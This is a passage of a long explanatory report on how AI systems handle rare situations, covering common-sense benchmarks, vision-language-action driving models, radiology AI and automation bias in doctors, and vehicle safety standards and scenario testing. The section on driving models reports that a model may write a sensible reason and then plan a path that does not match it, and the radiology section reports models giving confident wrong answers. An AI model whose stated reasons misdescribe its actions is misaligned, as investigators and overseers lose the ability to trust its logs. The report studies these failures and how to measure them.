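The title's claim that people still do better therefore rests on a gap of 1.8 percentage points, or about four questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions, and the human baseline comes from nine people who answered some of them. With 213 questions, a score of about 82% has a margin of error of roughly five points in either direction, before allowing for variation among the nine people. The test can no longer show whether people are better than the best model.

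Each question has six options, so random guessing would score about 17%. In the 2025 table, GPT-4o scored 17.8% and its smaller version 10.7%. The smaller model's below-chance score suggests that the questions steered it toward wrong answers, as one would expect of trick questions. People also fall for some tricks. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly fails one question in a collection of school arithmetic problems, and that people get it wrong too.

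### Games without instructions

A model may have read something very similar to an everyday test question. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to rule this out by putting the player into small games without explaining the rules or the goal, which the player has to discover by trying things. The score depends on how many games the player completes and how many moves it needs compared with people.

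When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but no leading AI system reached 1%. R&D World reports a top score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for the new model on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with 0.50%.

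Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. On 96% of the levels it completed in that run, it needed fewer moves than the median person. OpenAI describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The model was the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference comes from the software around it. A safety team that tests a model in one harness and installs it in another has therefore not tested the system it is using.

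These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that machine learning is in principle unable to handle novel situations. Prior practice on similar games might explain part of the rise, but Astra still had to work out rules it hadn't been told. Cummings wrote in 2021 that forming alternative plans was beyond such systems "at least for the foreseeable future", but that is no longer true for this kind of task.

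The games also leave much more room for error than a road does. They pause until the player's next move, and a bad move only loses points. The taxi in San Antonio could not test the water's depth by driving in and then try something else if it was too deep. ARC Prize also observes that leading models either learn how a game works and then play about as efficiently as people, or don't learn it at all. If models behave the same way in traffic, a car that has handled many strange scenes smoothly might give little warning before it fails to interpret one.

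### Models that give a reason and a path

Self-driving researchers are trying to use this general knowledge through vision-language-action models. Such a model cuts the camera images into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which it can process the same way as words. It adds the car's recent movement and, in many designs, an instruction such as "turn left". It then writes a short explanation one word at a time, such as that it must stop because a worker is holding up a stop sign. Each word becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Finally, the model produces a path, a list of positions where the car should be over the next few seconds, and ordinary control software steers and brakes to follow it.

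Uber's software had to assign Herzberg to one of four classes before it could predict anything. A model that can describe a person walking a bicycle across the road doesn't have that particular problem. Knowledge from text can also influence the car's path through the model's explanation. In Koopman's example of the two stop signs, the model could write that a worker is holding the pole, so the car should wait until the worker turns the sign.

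But the model can go wrong at each stage. It may miss the sign, or detect it and draw the wrong conclusion, as the language models did with the car wash. It may also write a sensible reason and then produce a path that doesn't match. Training encourages the reason and the path to agree but doesn't guarantee it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, the 2026 paper with the broad definition of the long tail, is named after this problem. An investigator who reads "slowing for pedestrian" in a car's log therefore can't assume that the car slowed for that reason, or that it slowed at all.

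NVIDIA built its Alpamayo-R1 model to handle rare driving situations. In the company's own tests, reported in 2025, adding reasoning improved the accuracy of the planned path by up to 12% in difficult cases, compared with a version that produced only a path. Further training rewarded the model for matching its actions to its reasons, which raised the agreement between them by 37%. Both figures are relative improvements. They make a reasonable case for the method, but a model whose paths are more accurate on average can still plan one through a closed lane.

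Waymo's dataset of rare driving scenes, by Xu, Lin and colleagues, lets other researchers test their models on the same material. It has 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each, filmed by eight cameras. The model has to plan the car's path for the next five seconds. For a critical moment in each scene, human raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, and the model's score depends on how close its path comes to the ones they rated highly. In Waymo's 2025 competition, which used scenes whose ratings the company kept private, the winning model averaged 7.99. The human driver's own path scores a little over 8 by the same measure.

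The apparent match with human performance comes from a test that only compares paths. The car never drives the path the model chooses, so a small error cannot grow, and the other drivers do what they did in the recording. A path with a pause at a junction may look fine for five seconds and still confuse everyone else there. NVIDIA also ran simulations in which the model's choices affect what happens next, and tested the model in a real car. Those tests are closer to real driving, although the company ran them on its own product.

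### Time to think

NVIDIA reported that Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce its reasoning and path in a car. At 40 mph, the car would travel less than 2 metres in that time. This is fast enough for traffic, but it leaves time for only a short explanation.

The best results on common-sense questions and games come from models with no limit on computing or response time. R&D World notes that Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 required substantial spending on computing. When Anthropic tested how well language models could control simulated robots, it paused the simulator while the models worked out each action, because many would otherwise have failed simply by reacting too slowly. Pausing is a sensible way to test whether a model can choose the right action, but it doesn't test whether the model can choose it in time to avoid a pedestrian.

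It is unclear how much common sense a model loses when it has to hurry. In Tang's test, extended thinking raised accuracy by only about three points, and it made models worse at some kinds of question, such as simple physics for GPT-5.4. But the versions without extended thinking could still write out an answer at their own pace, and none had to interpret moving images at the same time.

Common sense is therefore present but unreliable in the leading language models when they have time to answer. Their results on SimpleBench and ARC-AGI-3 are now too good to say they have none, but one model recommends walking across the street to have tyres fitted to a car. Common sense in decisions made within a tenth of a second in rare scenes is largely unmeasured, because speed and judgement have mostly been tested separately and many of the tests were run by the companies that sell the systems. Cummings's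 practical warning still holds, but her theory of why machine learning fails needs revision.

### Why a high average is not a safety limit

A good average can hide a serious failure in one kind of situation, as Waymo's crash record did with school buses. The mix of situations in a benchmark may also differ from the mix that the system meets in use. Suppose a car is tested on 1,000 road scenes and fails only the ten that show a worker with a hand-held stop sign. It scores 99%, but in a district with roadworks on every route, it may make the mistake several times a day. A test can also overstate how often a system fails in use, as in Wu and colleagues' test, where the researchers selected requests for their difficulty.

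Even a perfect score would not rule out failures. By the rule of three, 213 correct answers out of 213 on SimpleBench would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.4%, and passing all 4,021 of Waymo's rare scenes would be compatible with up to about one failure in 1,300. Neither test is a random sample of the situations a system will meet.

An average score also doesn't show whether failures are scattered or concentrated. Suppose two models are both right 90% of the time, but one makes errors at random, whatever the question, while the other always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong. A team could make the first model much safer by asking every question twice and stopping whenever the answers differ, because both answers would be wrong only 1% of the time. The second model would give the same answer both times, so the team would still be wrong 10% of the time.

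Real models are a mixture of the two. Of Tang's 100 questions, all eight models answered ten correctly on every run, and no model ever answered three others correctly. On those three, a second model would have confirmed the first one's mistake.

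## Medical image reading: rare findings and doctors who follow a wrong suggestion

In hospitals, the person who checks an AI system's answer is usually a doctor. This check works only if the doctor notices what the software misses, and both are most likely to make mistakes on rare findings. AI models still make many mistakes on difficult scans, and in several experiments doctors who saw a wrong suggestion did much worse than without one. AI support also raises many doctors' average accuracy, so a hospital's overall results can improve even as its results on rare cases get worse.

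### Rare subtypes behind a good average

One label on a medical image can cover different kinds of patients. "Collapsed lung", for example, includes both patients already treated with a chest tube and patients not yet treated. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) introduced the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets like these, and reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important ones.

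A model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, the kind of shortcut Geirhos and colleagues describe. In this invented example, a team tests two versions of a model on 1,000 X-rays that all show a collapsed lung.

| | Treated patients (950) | Untreated patients (50) | All patients (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 912 detected (96%) | 35 detected (70%) | 947 detected (94.7%) |
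| New version | 931 detected (98%) | 20 detected (40%) | 951 detected (95.1%) |

The new version has the better average, but it misses 30 untreated patients instead of 15, and untreated patients most need the diagnosis. A smaller test might not reveal the problem even to someone looking for it. A set of 200 such X-rays would contain about ten untreated patients, and if the model detected four of them, its true detection rate in this group could be from about 12% to 74%.

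The 2019 paper describes three ways to find such subsets. Experts can add finer labels, people can search the model's errors for a pattern, or software can group similar images and compare the groups' error rates. Finer labels help only with subtypes that somebody has thought of, and hospital records often omit details such as how the technician took the image. Automatic grouping usually relies on the model's own internal features. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), training encourages a network to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the label, so the trait that explains the errors may be missing from those features. Some training methods improve results for a model's worst group, but according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), they typically assume that developers already know, or can estimate, who belongs to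 it.

### General models on difficult scans

Many patients and junior doctors now show scans to general-purpose chatbots. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one clear diagnosis. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%.

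Two months later, the same team tested a newer model and reported the result in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Gemini scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. But the 45% reported for trainees is doubtful, because the original paper also gives their scores by type of scan (57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays), and no weighting of these gives 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, they average 56%. If that is the right figure, Gemini had caught up with the trainees but not clearly passed them.

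The prompt in that first test required the models to name a single diagnosis and express no uncertainty. The second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and lets them answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, the strongest models came close to the radiologists.

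The different results on the two measures suggest that the leading models now lag behind radiologists more in withholding an answer when they should than in naming the disease. The lab behind the test had announced a full paper but not yet published it, so outsiders could not check how it selected the cases or the radiologists.

In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) chose 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, that each contained something they expected to defeat pattern matching. In some, a second injury was easy to overlook, and in others the right decision was not to intervene. They tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, through the interfaces the public uses. The best two passed eight cases each, and the seven together passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21%.

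These low scores are weak evidence of how the systems would perform on ordinary patients, because the researchers selected the cases for their difficulty. The scoring also compares each answer with what happened to the patient, so it doesn't show how many cases a doctor would have solved from the same image and short history. The systems' shared failures are more informative. All seven failed the same 11 cases, but if each attempt had an independent 79% chance of failing, they would all have failed only about six. In nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems picked the same wrong option. A second chatbot may only repeat the first one's mistake, as on the hardest questions in Tang's test.

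The format of the question also mattered. Six of the scenarios appeared as both multiple-choice and open questions, with the same patient and images, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed with the format. A hospital that relies on a multiple-choice score may learn little about how a model answers a doctor's open question.

Models built for radiology may do better than general ones. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) tests models on material in the format of two British radiology exams, and no general-purpose model passed any of the 70 papers in one format or the 16 in the other. But the company that wrote the report sells a competing specialist model, and it chose and scored the test.

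### Findings that nobody asked about

On one hip X-ray in the *ClinEdge* test, all seven systems missed the second fracture. Radiologists have a similar problem, long known as satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes them less likely to notice another. A model can also omit a finding because the prompt was about something else.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this mainly in radiology. He combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight life-threatening findings, such as air trapped around the lung under pressure, to make 64 written scenarios. Four models received each scenario with three different instructions: report all clinically significant findings, work up the nodule in detail, and report only on the nodule.

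For each scenario, Shin recorded whether the model reported the dangerous finding under the open instruction (R_open = 1 if it did, 0 if not) and under the narrower one (R_task). The gap is

gap = R_open − R_task,

averaged over the scenarios in which R_open = 1. The restriction matters because a model that never reports the finding might simply be unable to recognise it. By counting only findings that the same model could report, Shin measured what the narrower task made it leave out.

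With the open instruction, the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a nodule work-up, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The two OpenAI models still completed the work-up in about nine out of ten scenarios, so they would have scored highly on a test of the requested task alone. When told to report only the nodule, all four models omitted the danger every time. This is less worrying because the instruction explicitly required the omission, whereas a doctor who asks for a nodule work-up has not asked the model to leave out a collapsed lung.

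Three larger models differed widely on a smaller set of 24 scenarios. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported almost none of the dangerous findings under the narrower instructions, although GPT-5 had only nine usable pairs of answers for the nodule work-up. Claude Opus 4.8 reported between 83% and 96% of them, and wrote in one answer that it could not ethically ignore the finding. Larger models and models that reason before answering were not reliably safer.

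Shin also pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the first four models to count the ribs. GPT-4o and its smaller version never mentioned either object. The two Claude models mentioned the star about half the time. The test copies a well-known experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla. Doctors and models can therefore share this failure, which is a problem when they are supposed to catch each other's omissions.

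The study has several weaknesses. In the written scenarios, the dangerous finding was in the text, so the models didn't have to recognise it in an image. The image test used a star instead of a disease, and two of the 12 source images turned out not to be X-rays. Two language models judged the answers, with spot checks by Shin, who worked alone. A trial on real chest X-rays produced some similar omissions, but the judges disagreed too often for a reliable count.

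### What doctors do with a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

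A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Some of the marks pointed to harmless features of the blood vessels. The table compares the two experiments by the readers' experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | The same scans rated normal, false alarm from the AI |
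|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. On the brain scans, it seems to have protected the most experienced readers completely, but each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings. On the mammograms, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

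The mammography readers always saw a suggestion, so the difference between the two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated, which limits what the figures show about a real product. Thirty percent of the later suggestions were wrong, which might have made an attentive reader suspicious.

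A 2026 experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham avoided the first two problems. Ten readers examined mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers the tool had missed. On these 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

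False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The tool gave each mark a score out of 100, and readers may have taken low scores as reassurance. On one normal mammogram, where the highest score was 35, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did with the tool.

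When the tool was on, eye-tracking cameras recorded fewer and shorter fixations on images of the missed cancers, but the changes were only about 4 to 6%, too small to clearly show that readers had simply stopped looking. Some may have looked at a cancer, noticed that the software had not marked it, and dismissed it.

Part of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a second opinion, whether it comes from a machine or a person. Shin cites an experiment in which doctors who received inaccurate advice on chest X-rays performed about 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from AI or from a human colleague.

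### The average gain

AI support often makes doctors better on average. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports improved accuracy in breast cancer detection. In the test, 12 radiologists read 150 cases, half of them with cancer, according to Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening*. The improvement was modest. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that sensitivity and specificity were comparable with and without AI.

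In that experiment, the radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is true if the tool marks the right places. If the tool misses a cancer, the same habit leads radiologists to spend less time on the area that contains it.

In Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* found that AI support raised sensitivity from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior residents and from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior residents. Consultants went from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance. Less experienced readers also tend to gain more in other studies, but wrong suggestions hurt them the most in the Dratsch experiment. A hospital that gives the tool only to its juniors could therefore see the largest improvement in detection, but also the most harm when the tool is wrong.

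Evidence from actual screening is stronger than evidence from reading-room studies of selected cases. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, large trials such as MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, suggest that AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44% without finding fewer cancers. This helps a health service short of radiologists, but the total number of cancers found can stay the same even if screening misses more cancers of a rare type.

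### Why two separate scores do not predict the team's

Suppose an AI system and a doctor each miss 10% of cancers. If their mistakes were independent and either could flag a cancer, together they would miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In practice, the same cases are often hard for both, and seeing the software's answer changes the doctor's. If the doctor misses 61% of the cancers that the software has missed, as the Nottingham readers did at the median, together they miss at least 0.1 × 0.61, or 6.1%, and more if the doctor also dismisses some correct alarms.

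Let m be the share of cancers that the AI misses, a the doctor's sensitivity on those it marks, and b the doctor's sensitivity on those it doesn't. The team's sensitivity is then

(1 − m) × a + m × b.

Testing the AI alone or the doctor alone can't measure a or b, because both describe how the doctor responds to the AI. As a rough illustration, suppose b is 71% without the tool and 39% with it, as in the Nottingham experiment, and the tool raises a from 80% to 90%. Suppose also that the AI misses 10% of common cancers but 60% of a rare type.

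| | Common cancers | Rare type |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Doctor alone | 79.1% | 74.6% |
| Doctor with AI | 84.9% | 59.4% |

With these numbers, AI support helps when the AI misses less than about 24% of cancers of a given type and does harm when it misses more. If the rare type makes up 1% of all cancers, a screening trial would still show an overall improvement of about 5.6 percentage points. The Nottingham researchers included many cancers that the tool had missed, so the drop from 71% to 39% may be larger or smaller in a clinic.

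Laboratory results are hard to apply to clinical practice for two further reasons. Cancer was present in two thirds of the Nottingham cases, but in North American screening the figure is about 0.4%, according to Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). He warns that readers miss more disease as it becomes rarer. A tool that is wrong much less often than the one in the Dratsch experiment may also make readers complacent, as in the Tempe crash.

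Doctors' own skills may also decline as they work with AI. The Decoder describes a Polish study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they got used to having it, and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But if the effect is real, a doctor's accuracy before the tool was introduced overstates how good a safeguard that doctor will be a year later.

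### Remedies and their measured effects

When the Dratsch experiment appeared, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported several suggestions from the experiment's lead researcher. Software could show the probability of each output, and hospitals could teach users how the system reasons and make them feel accountable for their decisions. Later experiments partly test the first two suggestions.

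Showing a probability can help only when there is an output to attach it to. The Nottingham tool displayed scores, and readers did better on its false alarms. A missed cancer had no mark or score to warn the reader. The numbers can also mislead, as Ferdous found with photographs of food. For medical images, *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits in which models gave wrong answers with an average stated confidence of 82 to 97%.

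AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study led by Jiyoung Song in Seoul, in which ten readers examined 100 chest cases with suggestions and reasons from a language model. Better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. Higher expertise reduced those odds by 46%. In one case, the model gave a persuasive argument for the wrong tumour, and four of five readers accepted it.

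A general warning that an AI system is unreliable seems to do little to stop clinicians from following its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which they followed incorrect advice even after such a warning. The warning doesn't help them identify which scans the software got wrong.

Another idea is to have doctors decide before they see the AI's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents rated mammograms this way and then explained any changes. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, as intended. Others trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When residents changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

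Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make a doctor stick to a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied examinations for early cancer of the gullet. Correct AI advice led examiners to change a wrong initial decision to a right one in 8.3% of cases, but in 16% they disregarded correct advice and ended with a wrong diagnosis. Deciding first therefore doesn't determine how a doctor will resolve a disagreement with the AI.

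A stricter rule would let the doctor add findings after seeing the AI's answer but not remove any. If the Nottingham readers had worked under this rule and searched as carefully as they did alone, they would have kept their 71% on the cancers the tool missed. They would also have kept their false alarms and lost the improvement from 21% to 39% on healthy cases. In screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, that could mean many unnecessary recalls.

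Software makers can instead lower the threshold at which the tool marks something, so that it misses fewer cancers. The Nottingham researchers favour fewer misses, because readers could often dismiss false alarms. But they don't want the tool to achieve this by adding more marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

RadLE 2.0 calculates that several language models would have scored much better if they had said "I don't know" more often. Under that test's scoring, a confident answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A hospital would want a higher threshold, because the harm of missing a cancer is greater than the benefit of a quick answer. *Answer or Defer?* notes that methods for setting such thresholds usually rely on data resembling the cases the model will meet, which makes these methods poorly suited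 to rare diseases.

A second model can check for what the first left out. Shin gave another model GPT-4o mini's nodule reports and the original descriptions, with an open instruction to flag anything critical that was missing. The second model flagged the dangerous finding in all 24 scenarios that contained one, and raised a false alert in three of 24 others that did not. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to about one finding in eight. It also had a written description of the finding. On a real scan it would have to recognise the finding in the image, which all seven models failed to do on one hip X-ray.

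## Testing road vehicles for situations nobody has listed

The researchers who tested radiologists with AI support knew which scans the software had got wrong, and had chosen many of them for that reason. Engineers testing a driverless car don't know all its failures in advance. They can list hundreds of situations the car must handle, but may leave out one in which someone is later injured. Safety standards for road vehicles therefore require engineers to search for hazards that are not on the list and to record the risk that remains when the search ends.

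### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with vehicles that cause harm even though no part has broken. It applies, for example, if a car brakes hard on an open road because its radar has mistaken a metal plate for an obstacle. The plate is a triggering condition, a circumstance that leads working equipment to behave dangerously. Another standard applies if a faulty chip disables the brakes.

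Engineers who follow the standard sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous for that vehicle.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A red traffic light on a clear day | A strange scene that the car would handle safely anyway |
| Hazardous | A stopped school bus, after the company learns that its taxis drive past | The same bus, before anyone has noticed the fault |

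Reporting the fault makes the school bus a known hazard instead of an unknown one, but the children are in as much danger as before. The bus remains a hazard until engineers have changed the car or restricted where it drives, and tests have confirmed that the change works.

For known hazards, engineers write tests around each triggering condition, such as metal plates of several sizes approached at several speeds. They correct the car and repeat the tests until the remaining risk is acceptable. To find unknown hazards, they test without a particular danger in mind, using long drives on public roads, random combinations in simulation and searches for failures. They add whatever they find to the known hazards. The company has to decide beforehand how much risk it will accept and how much testing would be enough evidence. It keeps watching for new hazards after the car is on sale.

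Diagrams of this process usually show the groups of known and unknown hazards both shrinking. Engineers can count the known hazards, but they can estimate how many unknown ones remain only from how often testing still turns up something new.

### What a safety case records

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating driverless vehicles, which was first published in 2020. It requires the company to write a safety case, lists many topics the company must consider, and calls for independent assessment of the result. It doesn't set a pass mark or a required number of test miles.

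An invented entry for Koopman's example of a road worker with a stop sign might contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The taxi stays stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow" |
| Argument | The taxi detects the sign, recognises that a person is holding it, and waits |
| Evidence | 3,000 simulated tests and 200 tests on a track, all without a failure |
| Remaining risk | By the rule of three, up to one failure in 1,000 in simulation and one in 67 on the track; only two designs of sign tested at night |
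| Indicator in service | Any taxi that moves past a worker whose sign still says "stop" |

The last row is what UL 4600 calls a safety performance indicator, a measurement that can show that a claim is false once the vehicle is in use. One such event should make the engineers re-examine their argument, even if nobody was hurt. A company can't describe a hazard it has never thought of under "remaining risk", so indicators are the part of a safety case most likely to reveal one. They work better if some are broad, such as any sudden braking that the engineers can't explain.

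The company writes the case for its own product, and a persuasive argument can distract from thin evidence. The review therefore depends heavily on assessors who are willing to ask what is missing.

### The rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The two regulations are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They cover automation Levels 3 to 5, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A Level 3 car drives itself but may prompt a person to take over, while a Level 5 car never needs a person to do so.

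A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life. It must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its test tools are credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, also lists a documented safety case and a system for monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is in use. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that vehicles need a data recorder and must drive at least as well as a competent human. Bennett Jones notes that the software may not rely on learning new behaviour while it drives.

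The rules contain few fixed tests. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair explained that the drafts depended more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft without a single performance threshold. Draft guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers normal, critical and failure situations but creates no new obligations.

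This approach suits a problem with no complete list of situations, because a manufacturer could tune its software to pass any fixed set of tests. It also relies heavily on the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case. Comparison with a human driver is not a sufficient safeguard, since a car can perform better than the average driver overall and still respond wrongly to school buses. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, sensibly calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

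The vote in June did not make the requirements binding on every manufacturer. Sources disagree on when the rules enter into force. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. Each date may belong to a different instrument, as UN Regulations usually take effect about half a year after adoption. Canada has to enact the framework before anyone can enforce it there, and China is drafting more detailed mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian news report.

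### What testers say they lack

A safety case depends on the tests behind it, and many testers are dissatisfied with theirs. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (December 2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 people who test automated driving systems, 59% of them in research institutes. They then asked some participants to explain their ratings, and 58.9% of the responses cited too little diversity in corner cases.

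The 58.9% is a share of responses rather than of practitioners. It fits 43 responses out of 73, but Liao and colleagues report only 27 people in the follow-up, so some must have answered several questions. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and 5,200 emails to addresses found on the software site GitHub, and acknowledge that engineers on confidential projects may be under-represented. The complaint was still at least as common in industry as in research, since industry supplied 53% of the responses that named it and 41% of the original participants.

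One respondent wanted a test in which a car travelling fast through thick fog at night meets a black animal crossing the road. Fog, darkness and animals are each familiar, but the combination is difficult. About half of the responses mentioned the gap between simulation and real roads, and 30% mentioned a lack of comprehensive test criteria. One tester said that a car can achieve a low collision rate by braking hard too often, which makes other drivers more likely to hit it from behind.

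### Scenarios from road data and crashes

The most direct source of difficult scenarios is real traffic. Engineers record ordinary driving and filter it for unusual events, which removes nearly everything, as it did for Waymo's dataset of rare scenes. They convert each remaining event into a simulation with the position and speed of every road user. They then vary the details, such as when a cyclist arrives, and run the new software through each version.

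Crashes provide fewer scenarios but more dangerous ones. Volvo's simulated variations of the Tempe crash are a small example. Researchers have also used language models to turn written accident reports into simulated trajectories, but Liao and colleagues note that these models have trouble with the reports' traffic jargon and unusual phrasing.

Both sources cover only events that have happened and been recorded. Police files describe crashes by human drivers, with causes such as drinking, falling asleep and looking at a phone. A tester relying on those files would not have thought to check whether a car's software discards a pedestrian's past movement whenever it reclassifies her.

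Another weakness of replaying a recording is that other road users do not react to what the car does. The tests on Waymo's dataset have the same weakness. Testers call this open-loop testing, as opposed to closed-loop testing, in which other road users do react. One respondent in the survey complained that open-loop tests make it hard to measure how perception errors affect the rest of the system.

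### Combining conditions systematically

Engineers can also build scenarios that nobody has recorded. They choose a set of conditions, give each a few values, and combine them. With ten conditions, such as weather, light and road surface, and four values for each, there are

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

combinations. At one minute each, running them all would take two years of simulated driving, and this is a very small model of a road.

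Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every two values from different conditions appear together in at least one test. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them.

Thirty tests are enough to cover every pair of values among ten conditions with four values each. Sixteen well-chosen tests can cover every pair among five conditions. These tests can be extended to ten conditions by giving each of the five a twin that takes the same value in all 16 tests. The only pairs still missing are those in which a condition and its twin take different values. A condition and its twin can differ in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, and one test can cover the same way for all five at once, by giving all the originals one value and all the twins another.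 Covering the missing pairs therefore takes 12 more tests, for a total of 28.

The saving comes at a price when a failure needs three or more conditions at once.

| Conditions considered together | Combinations that exist | Most that 30 tests can cover | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 720 | 100% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 3,600 | 47% |
| 4 | 53,760 | 6,300 | 12% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 30 | 0.003% |

Each test contains 120 triples, so 30 tests can cover at most 3,600. A team can therefore truthfully report that it has covered every pair when it has tested fewer than half of the triples. Thirty tests will probably not include a particular combination of four conditions, such as an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. Each condition has four values, so covering all triples takes at least 4³ = 64 tests, and covering all sets of four takes at least 4⁴ = 256.

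The choice of values can also leave gaps. If a test plan lists only dry, wet, snowy and icy road surfaces, no combination will include the damp road that Koopman worries about. Engineers also have to exclude impossible combinations, such as snow on a hot day, without excluding those that are merely unlikely.

### Searching a simulator for failures

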